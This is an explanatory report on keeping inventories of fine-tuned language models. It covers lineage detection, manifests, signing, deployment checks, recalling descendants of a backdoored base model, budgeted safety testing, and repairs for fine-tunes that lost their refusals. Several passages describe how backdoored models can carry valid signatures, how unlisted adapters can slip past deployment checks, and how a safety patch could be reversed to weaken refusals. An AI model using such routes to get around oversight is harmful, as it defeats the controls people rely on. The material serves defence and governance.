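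The meaning of a negative result also depends on how likely the model was to be a derivative before the test. A negative result would lower a 2% chance to about 0.3%, but if old emails and a matching configuration file had already put the chance at 50%, it would still be about 13%. For a medical or financial model, 13% is reason enough to look for better evidence, or to treat the model as affected until somebody finds it.

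### What a known parent leaves open

None of these tests can reconstruct an unknown training set. The lineage-tree method can suggest that a model was trained on particular documents, but only if the investigator already has those documents or similar ones. So the company won't know whether an adapter was trained on client files, for example, unless it finds the files or the person who used them.

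The weights can hint at what a fine-tune learned. Zhong and Raghunathan examined three popular instruction-tuned models and found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But these hints do not reveal the model's purpose, because the same weights could be used to suggest a decision for a claims handler to review or to make the decision automatically.

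Testers who know which base model a fine-tune came from can choose which published attacks to try first and have a baseline for comparison. They still have to test the fine-tune itself, because fine-tuning the same base can make one model safer and another less safe.

The inventory should record both the parent model and how somebody identified it. "Llama 3 8B Instruct, confirmed by weight comparison on 4 December 2026" is much stronger evidence than "Llama 3 8B Instruct, according to the uploader", and a colleague handling an urgent recall needs to tell them apart.

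## Keeping the inventory true through automatic registration and deployment checks

An inventory that people fill in by hand starts going out of date almost at once. Suppose a company has 40 fine-tuned models, each model changes once a month, and its owner updates the entry nine times out of ten. After a year, only about 28% of the entries (0.9¹²), or 11 of the 40, will have a complete history.

The alternative is to build record-keeping into the software that trains and runs the models. The training job writes a record that stays with the model's files. Software then hashes and signs those files, and each server loads only models whose hashes are in the inventory.

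### Why people stop updating records

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations put responsible AI principles into practice. It finds that documentation written by hand after development soon stops matching the data, code and settings it describes. One remedy it covers is DocML, which prompts developers to document a model in the program where they write its code. The prompts make developers less likely to forget, but someone still has to respond to them.

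Some details are lost before anyone thinks to record them. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, point out that developers often prepare data with improvised changes and set up their computers with commands they later forget. They also argue that keeping records takes effort and brings few immediate benefits. The person who needs the record may be a colleague handling a recall two years later.

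### A five-stage chain of records

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a working system that creates records automatically. A team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built it while adapting the DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research (problems such as scheduling and transport). Each of the five stages of this work saved a manifest, a small structured file, as soon as it finished.

| Stage | What the manifest contains | How it connects to the previous stage |
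|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on specialist text | Settings and lineage | Start of the chain |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Settings and lineage | The folder it loaded weights from matches the folder where the previous stage saved them |
| Conversion to Hugging Face's file format | Training run, checkpoint (saved version of the weights) and output folder | The converter writes down which run and checkpoint it used |
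| Deployment | Model files, training run, served name and web address | The launch script reads the manifest stored beside the weights |
| Evaluation | Benchmark scores and the whole chain behind them | Somebody supplies the deployment manifest, which is optional |

The team keeps one copy of each manifest in a central registry and another beside the thing it describes. For example, the manifest for a converted model sits in the same folder as its weights. If the registry is offline, or another team copies the whole folder, the model's history is still available.

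The system uses a served model's name and web address only to reach it, and identifies the model by the manifest stored with its weights. The team can therefore serve a new version under an old name without confusing the two versions.

Each link also has a confidence level. The highest means that one stage directly read the previous stage's manifest, the next means that two file paths matched, and the lowest means that there is not enough information to make the link. An inventory could use the same levels to show readers which parts of a model's lineage need checking.

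The links that depend on file paths are the weakest. The system's description mentions no hashes or signatures, so if somebody overwrote a checkpoint in the same folder, the paths would still match. The final link is also a risk because it is optional. An evaluation runs normally without the deployment manifest, but nobody can then automatically trace its scores to particular weights. A company that relies on test results for approval should make that link compulsory.

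Writing the manifest only when a stage finishes could also leave some models unlisted. Training software often saves checkpoints during a run, and an engineer might deploy one from a run that crashed. It is safer to create the record when the job starts and complete it at the end.

### Why training records usually cannot be rebuilt

Someone who loses the build log of an ordinary program can often rebuild the program and get a new log. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this doesn't work for training, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights.

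One cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. GPUs do many additions at once and may not finish them in the same order each time. These tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

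Even a faithful repeat of the training would give a different hash, and repeating it therefore can't show whether a surviving script and dataset produced a particular model. The SLAI team can add old runs to its registry only by pointing the software at configuration files, checkpoints or converted models that somebody kept.

Some later steps, such as quantization, are repeatable. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format widely used for quantized models. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the 4-bit models from the published information and failed every time. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact quantization recipe, they reproduced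 seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors.

An organisation that quantizes its own models should therefore save the software build, compiler settings, recipe and any calibration file. A colleague can then repeat the quantization and compare hashes, so they have to take only the training on trust.

### What registries record automatically

The table is based on documentation from Microsoft, Databricks, GitLab and MLflow, an open-source program for tracking training runs, and on Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for tuning jobs.

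| System | What it captures | What a person or script must do |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow's registry | The run, logged model or notebook that produced each registered version | Register the model, as a separate step or by adding a parameter to the training code |
| MLflow 3 in Microsoft Fabric | The run, parameters, metrics and datasets behind each logged model | Call the logging function |
| MLflow 3 in Databricks | The source run, datasets and registered versions, shown on one page | Log and register the model |
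| GitLab | The files and details that somebody supplies | Create the model, number the version, upload the files and, if wanted, link the job that made it |
| Google Cloud tuning jobs | The base model, the training data's location and any earlier fine-tune that the job continues from | Start the job |

Google Cloud's approach is the hardest to bypass, because the training service keeps the record. When a job continues from an earlier fine-tune, the service fills in the original base model, so the customer cannot mistype it. MLflow can be nearly as hard to bypass if the organisation puts the registration parameter in a shared training script. GitLab's registry depends most on people remembering to use it, although a script can register models through MLflow's interface.

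Developers seem to accept this kind of tool if it is lightweight. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories in which tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for managing whole workflows or checking models after deployment. A company will probably have more success by adding two lines to an existing training script than by asking every team to move to a new platform.

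### Where lineage breaks

#### Files that leave the system

For open-source models, Google Cloud writes the results of a tuning job to a storage folder that the customer chooses. Anyone with access can copy the files to another server, but the job record is not copied with them. A manifest in the same folder helps only if the person copies the whole folder. Automatic registration should therefore store the model's hash centrally as well, so that a later scan can recognise the copy even if it has been renamed.

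#### Adapters loaded while a server runs

A server that starts with an approved set of adapters can load others later. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes a command that loads an adapter into a running server, and an option that replaces an adapter with another under the same name. With another feature, a request for an unfamiliar model name makes the server look for a matching adapter in a folder or on Hugging Face and load it, so one request can put an unlisted fine-tune into service.

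vLLM warns against using these features in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. They work only if an administrator turns on a particular setting, so most organisations can simply leave it off. Those that need the feature could write their own loading plugin that checks the inventory first. They would also have to block the ordinary loading command, because the same setting enables both.

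#### A base model replaced under the same name

MLflow lets a team give a model version an alias, such as "champion", and later move the alias to another version. This makes it easy to update an application, but if an adapter's inventory entry names "champion" as its parent, the entry becomes wrong when the alias moves, even though nobody has edited it. vLLM has two ways to list adapters at start-up, and only the newer one can include the base model's name. Even with the name recorded, only the parent's hash would reveal that somebody has replaced the files behind it.

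### Signing models and linking their records

A hash can show that a file has changed, but not who made it. Digital signatures add this information. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anybody can use to check the signature:

signature = Sign(private key, H(manifest))

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing a single manifest that lists all the model's files and their hashes, instead of signing each file separately. To check the model, someone verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

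The person also has to check whose signature it is. IBM instructs users of its Granite models to confirm that a specific IBM identity signed the files. Without that step, an attacker could replace the model and sign the new version with their own identity, and the signature would still be valid.

Signing is spreading among large publishers. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But organisations almost never sign and verify AI models the way they do packaged software, according to the summary of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a 2026 talk at the developer conference DevConf.CZ.

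#### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. Somebody can validly sign a model after removing its refusals. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The signer can attach a test result, which shows who vouched for the result but not whether the test was any good.

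A signature also cannot rule out tampering before signing. Google (2025) recommends checking signatures when somebody uploads a model, deploys it or uses it for further training, but assumes that the training machines are trustworthy. An attacker who controls those machines can produce a model with a backdoor and a valid signature.

The signature on a base model doesn't cover its fine-tunes. CoSAI advises the person who modifies a model to sign the new version. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise argues that the base model's creator and the fine-tuning team should each be able to vouch for their own contribution.

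#### Connecting a child to its parent

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that hashes can't show that two models are related after any change to the weights, so a fine-tuned model's record must include its parent's hash.

A stronger version includes a hash of the parent's whole record. If r₀ is the hash of the base model's record, each later record has the hash

rₙ = H(weightsₙ, dataₙ, methodₙ, rₙ₋₁)

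If somebody edits the training data listed for the first fine-tune, its record hash, r₁, changes and no longer matches the value stored in the second fine-tune's record. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later record and get new signatures. A merged model's record works the same way but includes the record hash of every parent.

Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that store such hashes on a blockchain. That may help companies that don't trust each other, but within one company a signed log that nobody can edit unnoticed should be enough. Neither method can correct a false statement entered at the start.

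### Checking a model before it loads

A deployment check calculates the ID of the model that a server is about to load, including the base, adapter and chat template, and looks it up in the inventory. The logic is short:

```python
served_id = compute_id(base, adapter, transformation, tokenizer, chat_template)
entry = inventory.get(served_id)

if entry is None or entry.status != "live":
    refuse_to_load()
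```

Because the ID covers the whole combination, a new base model under an old name will fail the check. Hashing is also quick enough for most purposes. At an assumed two gigabytes per second, it takes eight seconds for a 16-gigabyte model and nearly seven minutes for an 800-gigabyte one. Hashing several files at once can shorten the longer wait.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a working tool that covers part of this. Kubernetes is software that starts and manages programs across many servers. When someone starts a program with a particular label, the tool first runs a small program that verifies the signature on the model's files. If the signature is wrong, the main program does not start. Sigstore calls the tool an early version still under development, though Red Hat lists it in its catalogue of products for businesses.

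The tool has three limitations for anyone hoping to stop unlisted fine-tunes:

- It checks only programs that carry the label, so an engineer who leaves the label off avoids it. The DevConf.CZ talk combines the tool with cluster-wide rules that block programs using unsigned models, which should help.
- It checks a signature, not an inventory entry. A model that the company suspended yesterday still has a valid signature.
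- It runs when a program starts, so it will miss an adapter that somebody loads an hour later.

The check for a model on a provider's service has to happen at the gateway, which can refuse any fine-tune whose name and account are not in the inventory. But the gateway can't detect a change to the weights behind an approved name.

The company must also decide what happens when the inventory is unavailable. Letting every model load would allow unlisted ones to run, but refusing them all could stop a hospital's systems from restarting. A reasonable compromise is for each server to keep a recent signed copy of the approved list. Engineers also need an emergency override that records who used it and expires after a day, or they will eventually switch the check off entirely during a crisis.

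### Recalling a defective base model

Suppose an insurer learns that a base model contains a backdoor. Eight of the insurer's models descend from it:

```text
Base model
├── Letter sorter
├── English replies
├── Polish replies
└── General insurance model
    ├── Claims model
    │   ├── Claims model, 4-bit
    │   └── Fraud alerts
    └── Underwriting model
```

If the inventory stores each parent–child link, one database query can follow them all the way down:

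```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected(id) AS (
  SELECT child_id FROM parent_links
  WHERE parent_id = '5f0e…77a2'
  UNION
  SELECT p.child_id FROM parent_links p
  JOIN affected a ON p.parent_id = a.id
)
SELECT name, owner, status FROM models
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM affected);
```

The first part finds the base model's direct children, and the second finds their children and repeats until there are no more. The insurer then changes the status of all eight to "suspended", and the deployment check stops any server from loading them again.

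Running servers will still have the models in memory, so the platform team has to restart them or unload the models. The owners should already have agreed on a fallback. Claims handlers can write letters themselves for a week, but switching off the fraud alerts without a replacement could be costly.

If nobody had recorded the general insurance model's parent, the query would find only the letter sorter and the two reply models. Seven of the eight links would still be correct, but the recall would miss five of the eight affected models, including the ones used for claims and underwriting.

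The query is more likely to miss a model at the end of a long chain. If each link has an independent 95% chance of being in the inventory, the query will find a direct child 95% of the time but a great-grandchild only 86% of the time (0.95³).

The insurer can guard against this by also listing every model that has no recorded parent and is not a known base model. That list would contain the general insurance model. The insurer should treat it and its four descendants as affected until somebody identifies its base by comparing weights.

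An organisation that wants to recall every model trained on a particular dataset needs to store links from each model to its training data as well as to its parent models. The Stanford researchers who examined LAION-5B recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software connected the dataset to those models.

### Who keeps the inventory true

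Nirujan and colleagues found that responsibility for AI failures is often spread across developers, data engineers, deployment teams and outside providers. Automatic registration does not solve that problem, because software cannot decide whether a risk is acceptable. Four duties need a named person or team.

The training pipeline should register each model, and whoever started the training job should be its owner until someone else accepts the role. Somebody outside the owner's team should approve the model for live use. The platform team, which runs the servers, should reconcile the inventory every week with the models loaded on them. The owner should decide when to retire a model, and the platform team should then remove it from the servers but keep its inventory entry. When an owner leaves the company, their manager should have to name a replacement before the personnel department closes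 the owner's account.

A few measures can show whether this is working. The figures below are invented for a company whose servers run 50 distinct models.

| Measure | Example | What a good figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Served models with a live entry | 46 of 50 | Models on servers that nobody checks |
| Requests that go to listed models | 99.5% | A rarely used model that makes important decisions |
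| Live entries with a parent hash | 45 of 51 | Parents that somebody identified wrongly |
| Live entries that no server loaded in the past 90 days | 5 of 51 | Little, though some models may run only once a year |
| Planted test models that the checks caught | 9 of 10 | Routes that the testers did not think of |
| Time to find and suspend all descendants in a practice recall | 3 hours | Missing links outside the branch used for practice |

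The first measure is the most important, but it covers only servers the company knows about. Planting test models is a useful complement because it doesn't depend on the company's list of servers. A tester tries to deploy harmless, unlisted adapters by different routes, such as loading one into a running server or leaving off a label, and counts how many get through.

### Whether strict checks drive work underground

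If a company's servers reject unregistered models, an engineer may run an experimental one on a laptop or a personal cloud account instead. The inventory would then look more complete even though the company knew less about the models its staff use. This is a serious objection to deployment checks, especially if registration means waiting weeks for approval.

The best way to keep engineers from bypassing the inventory is to make registration easier than bypassing it. The training job creates an entry with the status "proposed", so the engineer doesn't have to fill in a form, and the model can run immediately on test servers that accept proposed models. Those servers have no access to customer records or payment systems, and only a few named colleagues can use them.

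Permission should expire after a set period, such as 30 days, so that someone has to decide whether to seek approval for the model or retire it before colleagues come to depend on it. The first extension should take one click, but a second should require a conversation with the platform team.

One of the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed similarly proposes lighter checks for low-risk models, with fairness tests, explanations and human approval for riskier ones. However, they found that many of the studies offer designs or prototypes and few test them over long periods in real organisations. So there is good reason to think a fast path would reduce hidden work, but little direct evidence of how much.

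Automatic registration will be least effective with people who have something to hide, because they won't want a record of their training data however little effort it takes. A company still needs to search for unlisted models from time to time, even if every server it knows about passes the deployment check.

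## Testing the listed models on a limited budget

A complete inventory lists the models an organisation runs, but only tests can show whether they are fit for their work. Testing them all thoroughly is a big job. Han and Takahashi used 12,538 prompts from 15 benchmarks. Running the full set once on 40 fine-tunes would produce 501,520 answers, and running it three times would produce about 1.5 million.

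Running small models may cost less than one would expect from those numbers. If answers average 300 tokens and one GPU produces 5,000 tokens a second, half a million answers take about eight hours. Very large models take much longer, and providers charge for every token. The main expense is people's time. At a minute per answer, one person working full time would need more than four years to read them all. Somebody also has to write prompts for each model's specific task, which public benchmarks rarely cover.

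### Which models to test first

A simple ranking can use four factors, each scored from 0 to 2.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: who can send it prompts | A few named testers | Staff | Customers or the public |
| Permissions | Writes text from what the user supplies | Reads confidential records | Makes payments, changes records or decides cases |
| Users and others affected | A small team, for convenience | A department that relies on it | Patients, loan applicants or others it could seriously harm |
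| Distance from the tested parent | Same training, stored in fewer bits | More data of the same kind | New subject, language or purpose, or no tested parent |

It is safer to put any model with a 2 for permissions or people affected in the top group, and use the total to rank the rest. Ranking every model by total alone would let low scores offset a dangerous one. For example, a model that helps three nurses decide which patients to see first has few users but needs a full test.

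The distance score should reflect differences in data and use, because the size of the weight change is a poor guide to safety. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with copies of its base model whose weights were changed randomly by the same amount. Fine-tuning raised the measured rate of unsafe answers to Korean prompts by 14.1 points, while the random changes had no detectable effect. Applying only a quarter of the fine-tuning change still raised the rate by about 4 points. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also links the loss of safety to weight changes in particular directions, so a small change in one of those directions can matter more than a large change in another.

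### What a small test can replace

The smallest of the five test sets in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) has 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts and serves as a quick "lower-bound" check. The largest has 21,318. If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that refuses 90% of prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way with 100 prompts, 2 points with 1,000 and half a point with 12,538. Testing with 100 prompts would easily detect a drop like the small Llama model's, from 78% to 14% after training on code, but would probably miss a three-point fall.

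A small test can replace a full one between major assessments, for example after a nightly retrain. A model in a new role still needs a full test first, because the small test's obviously unsafe prompts do not show whether the model leaks a patient's diagnosis or treats loan applicants unfairly.

### How much scores vary by chance

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues tested 150 saved versions of fine-tunes made from two small base models. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes chance details such as the order of the training examples. They counted how many of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests.

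Some of the variation comes from the test itself. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the fine-tuned Llama models rebuked a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, but wrote the abuse on another attempt. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average harmfulness but made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

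In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four ordinary chat models, 20 times each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different verdicts on different attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from many attempts 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one attempt per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. The organisation should test at the temperature its staff will use.

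Single attempts are especially likely to miss occasional failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), models scored between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1 on a standard test with few repeats, but random failures persisted. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular request one time in ten, ten attempts have a 65% chance of catching it, compared with 10% for a single attempt.

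Repeating every prompt is still a poor use of a fixed budget. Suppose that a tester collects N answers by sending n different prompts k times each. The variance of the average score is

B/n + W/(nk) = (kB + W)/N

where B measures how much the failure rate differs between prompts and W how much the result varies between repeats of the same prompt. For a given N, the variance is smallest when k is 1. The general test should therefore use as many different prompts as possible, with repeats only for requests where one bad answer could do serious harm.

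### A plan for 40 models

The plan below applies this to 40 fine-tunes. "Own-task prompts" are prompts someone has written about the model's actual work, in the language its users write in.

| Group | Models | General prompts, sent once | Own-task prompts | Answers that a person reads | Total answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 12,538 | 200, sent ten times | 300 | 14,538 |
| Middle | 14 | 1,000 | 100, sent ten times | 100 | 2,000 |
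| Bottom | 20 | 100 | 50, sent once | 30 | 150 |

The whole plan produces about 118,000 answers and takes about 63 hours of reading, at one minute per answer read. Giving all 40 models the top group's test would produce about 582,000 answers and take 200 hours of reading.

The general prompts should be the same for every model. Chen and colleagues froze their set of 11,167 test cases before evaluating Thomson, which made the results comparable between models. The base model should get the same prompts, since a fine-tuned model's score means little without the base model's score to compare it with.

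Testing a model on a provider's service can get the tester's account flagged. While Fraser and colleagues were testing fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. Ten benchmark questions were almost certainly the cause, and they dropped them. A company whose products depend on its account should check with the provider before sending thousands of harmful prompts.

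Unlike the open-weight fine-tunes, these were less harmful than their base model, and OpenAI's training log showed a safety evaluation. The provider may therefore do some of the safety testing, but the customer still has to test anything the provider does not know about, such as the insurer's rules on disclosing a diagnosis.

### Setting a pass mark

If the pass mark had been between 73% and 82%, the random seed alone could have decided whether Fraser and colleagues' Llama model passed. A pass on one run therefore does not show that another run of the same training script would pass.

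The pass mark also needs a margin for chance. If an organisation can accept failures on at most 10% of prompts, it should require the top of the 95% range to be below 10%. That allows about 80 failures in 1,000 prompts, but only four in 100.

A team that keeps retraining can also get an unacceptable model through the test by luck. If each such model has a 10% chance of passing, five attempts with different seeds have a 41% chance of producing at least one pass. The organisation should record every attempt and give the chosen model a final test with new prompts.

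The same judge should score the base model and the fine-tune. Han and Takahashi used three AI judges, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. Using one judge instead of the majority could change the measured effect of a safety repair from positive to negative. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tested a Qwen model that had learned to answer multiple-choice science questions. It often answered safety prompts with a single letter, and an automatic judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. This is one reason to have a person read some answers from every model, including those in the bottom group.

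### When to test again

| Event | What still holds | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | The test prompts and pass mark | General and own-task behaviour, even if the training script is the same |
| New base model | The own-task prompts | Everything, on both the new base model and the fine-tune |
| New use, language or group of users | General results in the languages already tested | The new task, with prompts typical of the new users |
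| New permissions | Results for text answers | What the model does with the new tool or data |
| New chat template, temperature or quantization | Nothing, until a short test shows little change | A short test, then a full one if the scores move |
| New attack published against the base model | Results for older attacks | That attack, on every descendant |

Because a provider can update a model unannounced, its customers should also run a short test on a schedule, such as once a month.

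### A credit model that looked almost unchanged

Seth and colleagues describe two fine-tuned models that they tested and repaired with SafeTune. The first was an assistant for judging credit risk, trained on 1,035 loan decisions. They measured how often it refused harmful requests in general, how often it refused prompts that tried to elicit unfair lending, and how often it justified a decision with a protected characteristic such as sex or religion.

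| Version | General refusals | Fair-lending refusals | Biased justifications | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After a weight patch | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After the patch and steering | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

A general safety test would have shown a drop of only four points after fine-tuning, even though the model now justified nearly every answer to the lending prompts with a protected characteristic. But the model was unfit for lending before fine-tuning, because it refused only 8.3% of the fair-lending prompts and gave biased justifications two-thirds of the time.

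The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had about 24 prompts. In that case, fair-lending refusals fell from two to zero, which could easily be chance. The rise in biased justifications, from 16 to 23, is stronger evidence. If the two sets of answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time.

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. Strong steering in the later layers badly damaged the model's usefulness, so Seth and colleagues used a gentler version in the earlier layers. They write that this closed the remaining gap, which is true of fair-lending refusals, but biased justifications were still well above the original rate. The final version had the best general refusal rate of the four but gave biased reasons five times out of six, so a company that checked only general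 refusals would have approved it.

### A clinical assistant that only partly recovered

The second fine-tune was a clinical assistant based on Llama-3.2-3B, trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, barely changed, but its refusals on HarmBench fell by 29.5 points. It began to answer questions such as how to make illegal substances.

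| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy | Time to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | |
| Task Arithmetic patch | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA patch | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge patch | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

SafeMerge did best overall, but it recovered only about half of the lost HarmBench refusals. The repaired model failed to refuse 28% of HarmBench requests, compared with 13% before fine-tuning. RESTA reduced both AdvBench refusals and medical accuracy.

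Task Arithmetic shows why the strength of a patch matters. It adds a safety correction to the fine-tune's weights:

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tune + α(θ_safe − θ_base)

Here θ_safe is a copy of the base model with extra safety training, and α sets the strength. The table shows the result for α = 0.2. In a separate full-strength run, refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

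### Choosing what to do after a failure

The options for fixing a model depend first on what the organisation has kept, since a weight patch needs reference models and retraining needs the training data. Unlearning trains the finished model to avoid unwanted answers, and somebody has to supply examples of those answers. If a provider holds the weights, the customer is usually limited to filters and restrictions.

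Seth and colleagues compared the first three methods on four damaged models. The table gives average refusal rates over seven benchmarks.

| Model and training subject | Original base | Damaged fine-tune | Patch | Safety-constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
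| Llama 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The patch was enough for the mildest case, while retraining and unlearning did better in the others. But each result comes from a single run, and a model that refuses 99.1% of harmful requests may also refuse many harmless ones. In the wider comparison, one patching method reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero, and several retraining methods were barely better than ordinary fine-tuning.

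A team that retrains can also remove the most damaging examples. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, first fine-tune on all the data and test the result. If it fails, they give each training example x a harm score:

harm(x) = g(x) · s

Here g(x) is the slope of the training error on that example and s is the slope of a safety score. The score measures how much more likely the model is to begin its reply to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't help", than with "Sure". Training moves the weights against g(x), so a positive product of the two slopes means learning the example makes the model less safe. Hu and colleagues remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain and test again, and reject the job if the model keeps failing. This kept the success rate of harmful requests below 6%. However, the method depends on the safety test being accurate, and they exclude hidden triggers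 that the test would miss.

Removing data can also make the model less useful. In a medical experiment in *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), choosing examples to limit unwanted changes reduced accuracy, because most of the examples that taught medicine also affected the behaviour the researchers wanted to preserve. Training for less time is not a reliable fix either. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level with more passes through the data, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened at first and then improved.

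A filter is a reasonable choice if it can detect the harmful output. It could block instructions for making drugs, but it would be a poor remedy for the credit model, because deleting the word "religion" from an explanation hides the bias without changing the decision. Seth and colleagues added a filter to that model but did not report the filter's effect separately.

Restricting a model's use often works better when the model fails at one task. The credit model might still summarise loan documents, if it passed a test for that, while people made the credit decisions without its recommendation. Retirement is the right choice if the model has no safe use worth the cost of testing, or if nobody can repair it before it causes harm.

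### One patch for a whole family

Repairing 40 models separately is expensive, so Han and Takahashi developed a patch, called the Safety Direction Adapter, that an organisation makes once for each base model and applies to all of its fine-tunes. They find a refusal direction, v, for each layer of the base model by comparing its activity on harmful and harmless prompts. The patch changes selected weight matrices by

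ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

which makes the part of each matrix's output that lies along v larger by a fraction λ. With λ = 0.2, that part grows by 20%. Finding the directions took one to two minutes on a single GPU for the small models, and the patch loads like an ordinary adapter.

The table shows the average change in percentage points after patching, where negative numbers are worse.

| Fine-tunes tested | Resisting misuse | Declining to help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
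|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 from Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| 4 from Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| 4 from Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

Resistance to misuse improved in every group, but the models, especially the largest ones, also answered fewer harmless requests. Han and Takahashi built and tested the patch with different prompts from the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on other benchmarks.

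The patch also made some models worse overall, which the averages don't show. Vikhr-Instruct, which already resisted misuse better than its base model, gained only half a point on misuse and lost 4.8 points on harmless requests. Building the patch with ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts turned Vikhr's overall loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. Similarity between a fine-tune's refusal direction and its base model's did not reliably predict which models would benefit. For high-risk uses, Han and Takahashi therefore recommend testing each model with and without the patch before deciding whether to release it.

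The patch file needs protection too, because somebody could reverse its sign and use it to weaken refusals.

### A repaired model is a new model

Patching, retraining and unlearning change the weights, so the repaired model needs its own inventory entry. That entry should list the failed model or the original base as the parent, and its test and approval fields should start empty. Steering changes how the model answers without changing the weights, so the served model's ID should include it. After adding a filter, the tester should repeat the failed tests with the filter on.

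Applying one patch to all 40 fine-tunes saves repair work, but the company still has to test all 40 patched models because each is a new combination. The failed versions should stay in the inventory as "suspended", so that the deployment check blocks any that an engineer loads without the patch.
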